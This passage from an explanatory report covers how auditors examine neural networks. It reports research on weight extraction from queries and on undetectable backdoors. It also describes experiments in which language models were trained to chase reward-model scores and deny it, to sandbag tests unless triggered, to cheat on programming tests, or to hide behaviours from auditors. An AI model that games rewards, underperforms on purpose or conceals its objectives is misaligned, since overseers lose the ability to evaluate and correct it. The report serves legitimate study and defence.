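Suppose g runs only on a company's server. An auditor could write a small PyTorch model that sends x to the server and returns the answer. This wrapper gives the same output as g for every input, but the multiplications and the ReLU run on the company's server, where the auditor's copy of PyTorch can't record them.

With the current exporter, x has no value during capture, so the export should stop with an error when the wrapper puts x into a request. Strict capture won't help, because a network request isn't a tensor operation that PyTorch can write into a graph.

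The older exporter may appear to succeed. It runs the wrapper on an example input, say 50, and the server returns 50. The exporter treats this result as an ordinary number and stores it as a constant, so the resulting file returns 50 for every input, including 100. PyTorch's documentation for that exporter warns that ordinary Python numbers become constants during tracing and give wrong results if they should depend on the input. The current exporter also hard-codes such numbers. In one of PyTorch's examples, a network adds 7 to an ordinary number y, the user exports it with y = 3, and the graph contains only the sum, 10. If a wrapper always sent the same test query, the exported file would therefore contain the server's answer as a constant.

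The auditor can get a valid file by declaring the whole remote call to be a custom operator, telling PyTorch the shape of its output, and supplying a translation that writes a node named RemoteG. The file has one node and no weights, and it runs only on a runtime with an extension that contacts the company's server. A viewer shows a box with input x and output y, which the auditor already knew.

Exporting a surrogate also produces a valid ONNX file, but for a different network, which may lack g's spike. Even a surrogate that matched g on every possible input might have different weights. For example, halving the first weight and the bias of g's second unit, to 0.5 and −49.95, and doubling its final weight to 2000 gives a network with exactly the same outputs as g. No number of queries could therefore show which set of weights is on the server.

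Someone might still recover a model's weights from a service. They would then build a model object from those weights and export it, so the exporter would again be translating a model it was given.

Other converters also need the model itself. The converter for TensorFlow Lite, a format for running models on phones, accepts a saved TensorFlow model, a model object or a recorded function. The tf2onnx tool, which converts TensorFlow networks to ONNX, reads saved models and TensorFlow Lite files. All of these inputs contain the graph and usually the weights.

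### Weights, graph and operator code

Exporting a model to ONNX requires its weights, its graph, and code for every operator outside the standard set. People often group these requirements under "white-box access", but an investigator can easily have two of them without the third.

**Missing weights.** PyTorch can save a graph without the initializers that hold its weights, so that somebody can add them later. The result is a valid ONNX file that shows how the network is built, but nobody can run it without the weights. An investigator can also end up with only the graph by accident. An ONNX file can't exceed 2 GB, so large models keep their weights in a separate file, which is lost if someone copies only the main file. The main file can include a checksum of the weights file, which would let an investigator check that they have found the right one, but the format doesn't require it.

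A weights file lacks the model's computation graph. Even if the names and shapes in a weights file for g reveal what each number multiplies, the file doesn't show the ReLU, which has no weights. Somebody who assumed that the network only multiplies and adds would rebuild it as x + 1000·(x − 99.9), which gives −49,850 at x = 50 instead of 50. An exporter can't produce even this incorrect version from the file, because it has no code to run and so no operations to record.

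**Missing operator code.** Suppose the maker of g replaced ReLU with a custom operator called Gate and put its code in a compiled library. The auditor has all six weights and the Python code that lists the steps (multiply, add, apply Gate, multiply), but not the library.

Capture fails at first because PyTorch needs at least the shape of Gate's output. The auditor can guess that the output has the same shape as the input, and capture works once that shape is specified. Translation then fails because ONNX has no equivalent for Gate, so the auditor supplies a translation that writes a custom node named Gate. The export now succeeds, but no runtime can compute an output from the file, even though it contains the complete graph and every weight.

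The instructions for ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running these files, involve both registering a translation and extending the runtime in this situation. In a real example from OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running networks, a developer exports a network with a custom node called ComplexMultiplication and then has to build an extension library before OpenVINO can use it. These developers know what their operators do, but the auditor doesn't know what Gate does. If the auditor found out that Gate(z) is the larger of z and 0, they could translate it as Relu and wouldn't need the library anymore.

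An operator's name alone doesn't identify it. ONNX has an operator called Gelu, a smoother relative of ReLU, and Microsoft has its own Gelu in the domain com.microsoft. According to PyTorch's tutorial, they are not the same operator.

The set of standard operators also changes between ONNX versions. LF AI & Data, the foundation that hosts ONNX, announced that a 2026 release adds CumProd, which computes the running product of a list of numbers. An exporter targeting an older version has to build this operation from other operators or write a custom node.

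### Errors in conversion

An export can finish without an error and still be wrong, as with the vanished spike in the if-statement example. The older exporter also drops text outputs without a warning, and turns a labelled set of outputs such as {"foo": 1, "bar": 2} into the bare list (1, 2). If a calculation depends on a text input, the exporter replaces the result with the value it had for the example input. An auditor who studied such a file might never learn that the original network returned text or labels.

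A hand-written translation adds another risk because the exporter doesn't check that it matches the original operator. In PyTorch's Gelu example, the translation accepts a setting that chooses between the exact formula and an approximation, but ignores it. This is harmless in the tutorial, which uses the default setting, but a model that used the approximation would lose the setting on export.

PyTorch can check an exported file by running it in ONNX Runtime and comparing its results with the original model's, but this check is off by default. Like any test on sample inputs, it can also miss errors that don't affect the results for those inputs. If a bad translation of ReLU let negative numbers through, g would return −49,850 at x = 50, and the check would catch it. But if the exporter wrote f instead of g, a check at x = 50 would pass, since both return 50. For an investigation, it is safer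 to also compare the file's stored weights with the original's and test both versions on inputs near any thresholds the weights reveal.

Even a correct file can fail in the program that reads it. ONNX publishes a scoreboard of programs' results on its unit tests, which are small tests of individual features. These results are from May 2026, except onnx-tf's, which is from November 2025.

| Program | ONNX version | Operators supported | Test score |
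| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| onnx-tf, a converter from ONNX to TensorFlow | 1.17.0 | 185 of 193 | 90.19% |
| ONNX Runtime 1.25.1 | 1.21.0 | 187 of 201 | 85.00% |
| ONNX Runtime with OpenVINO | 1.21.0 | 178 of 201 | 75.75% |
| Apache TVM 0.11.1, a compiler | 1.18.0 | 134 of 196 | 53.60% |
| tract 0.22.1 | 1.21.0 | 109 of 201 | 33.17% |

The scores aren't failure rates for real models, because a unit test for an obscure operator can count as much as one for matrix multiplication. Tract's 33% therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of ordinary networks fail on it. All five programs would very likely run g, which uses three of the most common operators. The scores also don't distinguish between a program that rejects a file and one that returns a wrong number. A wrong number is much worse for an auditor, who may not notice it.

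The specification requires a program to support every operator in the sets that a model lists, or to reject the model. None of the five programs on the scoreboard supports the full standard set, so if they followed this rule literally, they would have to reject almost every model, including g. In practice, a runtime only needs code for the operators that a file uses.

### What an investigator can do with the file

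With a complete ONNX file and a suitable runtime, an investigator can run the network as often as they like, without the provider's query limits or the risk that the model changes between two tests. Free viewers such as Netron display the graph. PyTorch can also return any named intermediate value from a network it has just exported. For example, requesting b at x = 50 returns 50 and −49.9, the two units' values just before ReLU. The investigator can also edit the weights, for instance to confirm that the 1000 causes the spike.

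Formal verification programs such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou read ONNX files. They can use the interval bounds described earlier, along with tighter methods, to prove that an output stays within some limit. Each operator needs its own rule for carrying bounds forward, so a custom operator like Gate stops a verifier just as it stops a runtime. The investigator also has to supply the range of inputs, because the file for g gives the shape and number type of x but not its range of 0 to 100. For the app that halves every reading, the investigator has to know about the halving and use 0 to 50, or the verifier will report an output of 200 that no one using the app can get.

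That information belongs to the surrounding software, which an ONNX export of the network normally leaves out, along with any filters, hidden instructions or caps on the output. The export doesn't contain the training data either.

Gradients are usually missing as well, though an investigator can often recover them. ONNX models have been able to carry training information since version 7 of the file format, but this is optional, and a typical export contains only what a runtime needs to produce outputs. The investigator usually converts the file back into a framework, such as PyTorch, that computes gradients automatically. This works for g because the slopes of its operators are known. Relu's slope, for example, is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. For a network that uses Gate, the investigator would need the missing library or a description of what Gate computes. Even the library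 might not be enough, because code written only to run a network often has no backward pass. The investigator would then have to estimate Gate's slopes by changing its inputs slightly and measuring how its outputs change.

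## What has been proved about learning a network from queries or from its weights

For some networks, a person who can only send queries can work out almost every weight. For others, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can find, even with all the weights and the training data. An auditor might therefore underestimate what queries reveal and overestimate what weights reveal. Most of the proofs cover only particular kinds of network.

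### Changes that no query can detect

A network's outputs stay the same if you multiply any ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c. This is because ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) when c is positive. The rescaled copy of g in the last section, with weights of 0.5 and 2000 in place of 1 and 1000, is one example. The table applies this rule to g's second unit.

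| c | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight | Contribution at x = 50 | Contribution at x = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (original) | 1 | −99.9 | 1000 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | −999 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −49.95 | 2000 | 0 | 100 |
| −1 | −1 | 99.9 | −1000 | −49,900 | 0 |

The last row shows that a negative c doesn't work, which turns out to be important.

Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the outputs either, as long as each unit keeps its own weights. A layer of 256 units has more than 10⁵⁰⁶ possible orders. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, add that someone can merge two identical units, or delete a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, without changing the outputs. The version of f with a spare second path is an example, since its threshold could be 99.9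 or 12 and no query would show which.

This matters to an investigator who wants to identify the exact weights file on a server, but not to an auditor who only cares what the network does.

### How bends in the output reveal the units

The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear. It follows a straight line (or a flat sheet, if there are several inputs) and bends where a unit switches on or off. Canales-Martínez and colleagues call the inputs where this happens critical points.

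Four queries are enough to locate the bend in g. The answers at x = 50 and x = 51 lie on the line y = x. The answers at x = 99.95 and x = 100 are 149.95 and 200, which lie on the line y = 1001x − 99,900. The two lines cross at x = 99.9, the second unit's threshold. The slope rises there by 1000, which is the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. Because of the scaling rule, queries can't determine the two weights separately.

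This only works if one of the queries lands beyond the bend. A program can look for bends by comparing the slopes at the two ends of a range and halving the range whenever they differ. This search finds g's bend quickly, but it can miss a narrow spike in the middle of the range, because the slope is the same on both sides of the spike. Recovering weights from queries therefore doesn't solve the problem of rare inputs.

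With several inputs, the slope along each one jumps in proportion to the unit's weight on that input. Jumps of 6 and −8, for example, mean that the two weights are in the ratio 3 to −4. The jumps don't show which side of the bend the unit is active on. The formula 1001x − 99,900 + 1000·ReLU(99.9 − x) matches g on every input from 0 to 100, although its ReLU unit is active below 99.9 instead of above it.

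This missing plus or minus sign slowed progress for several years. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published an attack that recovers a network one layer at a time. The attack needs the sign of every unit in a layer before it can move on to the next, and in general it has to try every combination of signs. A layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues found ways to recover the signs in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with every extra unit. Their main method starts at a critical point and moves the input slightly in opposite directions. In g, moving from 99.9 to 99.95 changes the output by 50.05, while moving to 99.85 changes it by 0.05, so the unit must be active above the threshold. In a large network the other units add noise, so the program repeats the test at 200 critical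 points for each unit.

They tried this on a network that sorts small colour pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. It has eight hidden layers of 256 units each and 1,249,802 weights and biases. They estimate that finding all 2,048 signs would take about 32 minutes on a computer with 256 cores working in parallel. A single unit took 234 seconds on average, so one core would need more than five days. The estimate covers only the signs, and the rest of the recovery relies on the 2020 technique. In the five middle layers, the nudging method initially got 3 of 1,280 signs wrong, all among the results it had marked as doubtful and due for rechecking. Two faster methods got every sign right in the other three layers.

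### What the recovery assumes

The attack needs the exact numerical outputs, whether raw scores or probabilities, so it is grey-box rather than black-box in Casper and colleagues' terms. The network must consist of fully connected layers with ReLU or a similar rule with sharp bends. Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, qualify as a special case of fully connected ones. Canales-Martínez and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and the number of units in each.

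The attacker must also be free to choose the inputs. Blum and Rivest showed in 1993 that even deciding whether some three-unit network fits a fixed list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, but it suggests that an investigator who has a service's old logs and can no longer query it may find it hard to recover a network from them.

Later attacks do not need numerical outputs. They use the boundary between two classes, which in a ReLU network consists of flat pieces with bends where units switch on or off. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first attack that can in theory recover an equivalent network from labels alone. Extracting a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on one core. A month later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reported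 a polynomial-time attack, which extracted nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 units.

*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes the claim that the label-only attack takes polynomial time. A single unit that is almost always active can stop the attack, because the attacker has to see it switch off to learn its parameters, and this gets exponentially harder as networks get deeper. It is less clear how often such units occur. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found none in their trained networks. They also do little harm when the attacker sees numerical outputs, since a unit that never switches acts as a linear step that the next layer can absorb. More recent work addresses the other assumptions, as in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026).

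These results are still far from applying to a commercial chatbot. The CIFAR-10 network with 1.2 million parameters classified only 52% of its test images correctly, when the best image models, which were transformers, reached 99.5%. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list transformers and text inputs among the problems they left open. Language models present both problems, and an attacker can't change a word by 0.001 to see how the output changes. Small errors also accumulate from layer to layer. If a service rounded g's answers to whole numbers, the four queries above would give a jump in slope of 999 instead of 1000. That error is harmless in a network with one hidden layer but might not be in one with eighty.

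### Backdoors that nobody can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a network for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient (polynomial-time) test can distinguish the network from one that an honest company would have trained.

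They prove that the company can add a backdoor to any model so that an examiner with only query access to both the original and the altered network cannot feasibly find an input on which the two differ. Unlike with the spike in g, choosing inputs cleverly doesn't help unless the examiner can also forge digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. Seeing some doctored applications doesn't help anyone produce new ones either. The guarantee doesn't apply to an examiner who can open the network and look for the part that checks the key.

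The guarantee against examiners who hold the weights is far stronger, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for only two training methods, random Fourier features and a similar method for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Both begin with a layer of random numbers. The company interferes only with how it picks those numbers, and otherwise follows the agreed method on the agreed data. Even if the examiner sees the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers, no efficient test can detect the interference noticeably better than guessing.

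For such networks, the theorem also limits formal verification. Suppose a verifier never makes the mistake of certifying a network that small changes can fool. It then has to reject every backdoored network. If it regularly approved the honest ones, its verdicts would separate the two groups, which the theorem rules out. An efficient verifier must therefore reject nearly all the honest networks as well. (The interval bounds for g are still valid, because g doesn't come from either training method.)

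Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a weakness in the random Fourier features result. The backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage, because anyone can efficiently produce adversarial examples for those networks that are stronger than the ones the key provides.

The paper's own theorem fixes this, covers networks of many layers, and holds however much computing power the examiner has. If the network has n inputs and a first layer of m units, any test has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 inputs and 100 units that is 0.1, so an examiner who receives one of the two networks at random would guess correctly at most about 55% of the time. This part of the theorem needs no unproved assumption.

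Here, the key instead turns any input into a clearly different one that the network treats as almost the same, which could produce false matches in a security system. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one such pair of inputs, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard.

The theorem holds only under strict conditions. The first layer must be random, shrink the data, and stay fixed during training. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, which rules out ordinary ReLU because, in g, it turns both −49.9 and −48.9 into 0. The theorem uses leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers without setting them to 0. It also excludes most classifiers, because they shrink the data again to get down to a few labels.

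Bogdanov and colleagues built a small example for pictures of clothing, with n = 784 inputs and m = 256 units in the first layer. At that size √(m/n) is 0.57, so the formula gives only a weak guarantee, and they leave the exact figure for future work. The theorem is better evidence about what is possible than about any network in use.

They also suggest a benign use for the key. Whoever trained a network could prove they did by revealing the key, and anyone could check the claim with two queries.

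### Backdoors from poisoned data

All these theorems concern a dishonest trainer. An outsider who can only add bad examples to somebody else's training data has less power. Kaneko (2026) proved this for attacks that work through the labels, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If a network can learn a secret trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

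Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was hard.

In the proof, the defender has a supply of correctly labelled trigger examples. An auditor examining a new model wouldn't have these, though an investigator with records of several attacks might. The proof also doesn't cover trainers who choose the random numbers or write the weights directly, so it limits the scope of the earlier theorems without contradicting them.

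### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

The query-only theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify 'Master Problem' Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains that nobody has proved they exist. The theorems about examiners who have the weights assume that lattice problems are hard, except the one for ReLU networks, which assumes that it is hard to find a tightly connected group hidden in a random graph. AI systems overturned several beliefs about hard problems in 2026, so these assumptions need checking.

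The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that it is false, including versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that this doesn't directly break existing encryption. The backdoor theorems don't depend on the hypothesis. They assume that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution, and a problem can take longer than polynomial time without taking exponential time. For a problem of size n = 10,000, n³ is 10¹², 2 to the power √n, which grows at a rate between polynomial and exponential, is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ has more than 3,000 digits.

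The lattice results came closer to affecting the backdoor theorems. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some problems about structured lattices much faster than earlier methods, at least for enormous sizes. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity, which makes encryption more efficient, but the backdoor theorems use unstructured lattices. A group of independent cryptographers, quoted by thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, said Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems and no better attack by ordinary computers on either kind. The Block reports in *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) that Anthropic's other three papers made the company more confident in unstructured lattices.

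An earlier claim, if correct, would have affected unstructured lattices too. In August, Daniel Simon, known for an early quantum algorithm, claimed a fast quantum method for a problem closely tied to them. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) reported that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a computer-checked proof that the computation the method needs grows at least as fast as 2 to the power n/9.

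No published result has therefore broken the assumptions behind the backdoor theorems. But thezvi reports that unpublished advances at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted official warnings to move to post-quantum cryptography, and outsiders can't yet check what those advances affect. If lattice problems turned out to be easy, Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoored networks would still look like honest ones, but anybody could find the colliding inputs, so the key would give its holder no advantage.

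### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent or disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways.

The client can demand a mathematical proof that the company carried out the agreed training correctly. The company could cheat just by choosing the random numbers used in training, so the client has to supply them or generate them jointly with the company. Producing the proof takes much more computation than the training. The client also needs to know how the network should be trained, which is often the expertise it wanted to buy.

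Further training after delivery takes less compute and might disrupt the backdoor by accident, though Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. They left open whether their backdoors that are undetectable from the weights can also survive it.

The client can also add random noise to each input before it reaches the network, to mask the attacker's small, precise changes. This works only if the client knows roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who expects the noise can plan for larger changes, and enough noise to mask those may make the network useless for honest inputs.

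If the correct answers follow a simple rule, queries alone can get around a backdoor. Suppose a user of g knows that the correct answers add up, as they do for f, so that the answer for 100 equals the sum of the answers for 30 and 70. Querying g at 100 gives 200. Instead, the user can pick a random number r between 0 and 100, query g at r and at 100 − r, and add the results. In 99.8% of cases, neither query is above 99.9, and the sum is 100, which is correct. The user still doesn't learn whether g has a spike. Few of the tasks people give to large networks have answers that add up like this.

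## Experiments in which auditors of language models had different access

The proofs about backdoors cover small or specially built networks, so for chatbots the best evidence comes from experiments. Researchers train a flaw into an ordinary language model and give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. Because the researchers know, they can score the audit. In three such studies, auditors who relied on conversation with the model did poorly, but it is hard to tell whether access to the weights would have helped them.

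### A chatbot that chased high scores

Companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as a human judge would. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained a chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on documents describing these mistakes, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to seek high scores. The researchers also trained it never to admit to this tendency.

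Four teams then investigated the chatbot. Three had the model and a sample of its training data, while the fourth had only query access. After a period of open exploration, the researchers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. All the teams except the query-only team succeeded.

The successful teams had both white-box access and the training data, and the fourth had neither, so the result doesn't show that white-box access alone made the difference. A small part of the training data explicitly described the reward models' mistakes, and a team that found that part could read the list or ask the chatbot for everything on the subject.

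The fastest team succeeded after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active when the chatbot processed a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", and one of those features led the team to the documents. Anthropic later found the documents just as well without using the audited model, by searching the training data for text close in meaning to the same sentence.

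The autoencoder did better on a different task, linking a behaviour to its cause. If the chatbot puts chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the data for similar text only turns up more recipes. But the features active while the chatbot writes the recipe include some about reward models' mistakes, and switching those features on and off showed that they caused it to add the chocolate.

The experiment would have needed one team with only the data and another with only the weights to separate the value of each. The search result suggests that a data-only team would have done well. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

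Two later projects are relevant to the weights-only case. In one, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the chatbot from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. After they trained it to conceal its objective, query methods almost never revealed it. One autoencoder feature was active where the chatbot exploited a mistake, whether it was adding needless decimal places or recommending films. The same feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor might not have guessed what it meant, and the team did not run an audit to test this.

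They also point out that Anthropic had trained its original autoencoder on the documents about the mistakes, while they had trained theirs without them. The fastest team therefore benefited from the data both in building its tool and in following up the lead.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns activations into English. One network writes a description of a list of activations h, and a second network approximately rebuilds it as ĥ from the description alone. Training minimizes the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so the description has to carry a lot of the information in h. The networks score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means that ĥ is no better than the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy.

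AI agents with this tool found the cause of the score-chasing chatbot's behaviour 12% of the time without its training data, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Agents that had only conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never did. Access to the weights therefore helps somewhat even without the data, though 12% is far below the result for human teams with access to both, all three of which found the cause.

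### Models that hide what they can do

A model could mislead tests for dangerous skills by sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked one team to build sandbagging models and another to catch them. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic.

The builders supplied five language models. Two imitated a weaker model on some of the tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three did not do this, but the builders had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. The examiners received the weights and the test transcripts. In phase one they had 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people, to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes, but they could not train the models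 or use gradients. Phase two added 80 person-hours and allowed training.

The last two columns show how likely the examiners thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
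| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The examiners classified one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. After phase one they were confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average, but one or none about 19% of the time, so five models are too few to show that the examiners were worse than chance.

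Queries can sometimes detect sandbagging. In a trial game with simpler models, the examiners had only 40 person-hours, but reading transcripts and trying prompts mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagger. For the final game, the builders trained their models on the outputs of a weaker model, so the mistakes looked genuine.

The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts. Across many tests, they correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also responded to the harmless habits in honest models. The auditors couldn't tell which positive results were correct, and largely ignored the probes. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors would have done somewhat better by relying on them. However, the builders weren't allowed to train their models against the probes, as a dishonest developer could.

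Training was the most effective method. Training on a single correct worked answer from a test restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that kind of test, which is how the examiners caught Cedar. But honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, but are more cautious about using it for detection.

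More access also led the examiners away from a correct answer. In phase one they had suspected Oak because a change of prompt raised its score on a hacking test by 8 percentage points. In phase two they ran out of time before they could train it on that test, and their suspicion faded. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed Oak, and that training Yew would have helped clear it.

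Training on other tasks didn't work, so an examiner needs at least one correct answer to the kind of question the model may be failing on purpose. In this experiment, the rules allowed the examiner up to sixteen answers from a stronger model. An examiner testing the most capable model has no stronger model to ask, and may not have a human expert for some dangerous skills either.

The study can't show how much of the improvement in phase two came from the new access, because the examiners also had 80 more hours with the same models. Taylor and colleagues add that sandbagging that depends on a planted trigger may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops by itself.

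### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. For each behaviour, two versions learned it from documents that describe it and two from sample conversations that show it. One version in each pair received stronger training against confessing.

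The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It talks to the target, may use one extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if another model judges that any of the ten is right. Each target model is audited 16 times with each of 13 tool sets (ordinary chat alone, or chat plus one of 12 tools), for a total of 11,648 audits.

In March, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a success rate of about 37% with ordinary chat and more than 50% with the best tools. A later version of the paper has slightly different figures.

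| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

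The top three all use queries that an ordinary customer can't send. A chat service wraps each message in hidden markers that show whether the user or the chatbot is speaking. Raw text completion leaves the markers out, so the model just continues a piece of text. The second tool uses the markers to make the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the third supplies the opening words of the chatbot's reply. All three take the model out of the role in which it learned to keep its secret. Many commercial services don't give customers this control over the prompt format, so those customers can use only ordinary chat, at 35.5%.

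The helper model matters as much as the tool. It writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without it, the three tools were no better than ordinary chat.

The success rates behind these averages differed widely between targets. Raw text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, which makes sense because those models had seen their behaviour described in plain text. On models that had learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

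Tools that use internals followed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with stronger training against confessing. Their best result was on a model that argued against AI regulation. Ordinary chat exposed it in 1 of 16 runs and a sparse autoencoder in 8. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, exposed it in 14, but two of the query tools exposed it in 15.

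### From a clue to a conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent asked some generic coding questions and never tested for the cheating.

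In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. Other tools misled the agent. When it pushed a target's activations towards honesty, the target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became more and more excitable as a conversation went on, and the agent attributed this to flattery.

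The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and the agent, and a better agent might get more out of the same evidence. Human auditors can also underuse evidence. In the sandbagging experiment, the examiners set aside probes that were partly right.

The comparison between query tools and internal tools also isn't quite fair. The helper models wrote varied prompts and could follow hints from the agent, while the autoencoder and the activation oracles read activations from the same 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts brings up a model's hidden behaviour, the activations may reveal little about it, just as the second unit of g is inactive on whole numbers up to 99. An internal tool with a helper model to choose its prompts might do better, but AuditBench didn't test one.

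### Why the studies disagree

Sparse autoencoders helped one team win Anthropic's auditing game fastest, but they added little in AuditBench. The winning team's autoencoder had been trained on the incriminating documents, the team could search those documents, and the auditors were researchers rather than a small language model. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed.

Making a model write the user's messages had even more uneven results. It revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of samples from Anthropic's original chatbot, almost never worked on the replica, didn't help against sandbagging, and came second in AuditBench. Part of the variation comes from how success is counted. AuditBench scores whole audits, in which an agent may see many samples, so a technique that rarely works on a single sample can still succeed if the agent notices the clue. If 1.2%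 of samples contain a clue and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one clue in 100 samples is 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70%.

For a real audit, the most important difference between these experiments is whether they included models with nothing to find. Every model in AuditBench had something to find, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Anthropic's teams also examined a model with a real flaw. Only the sandbagging study included models without the flaw being tested for, and its examiners wrongly judged all three to be sandbagging in phase one. AuditBench's 58% therefore doesn't show how often an auditor would be right about a new model that may have nothing wrong with it.

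The studies agree that asking a model directly fails if it has learned not to confess, and that how the developer trained the model matters at least as much as which tool the auditor uses. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest, a larger gap than the one between the best tool and ordinary chat. Of the extra kinds of access that Casper and colleagues want for auditors, training data and fine-tuning have so far produced clearer results than reading activations.

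All of this evidence comes from planted flaws, which may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, while a problem that emerged throughout training might be spread more widely.

### How far developers trust the internal tools

Activation readers have helped researchers trace at least one flaw that nobody planted. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated English descriptions from its activations, which suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as something other than English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

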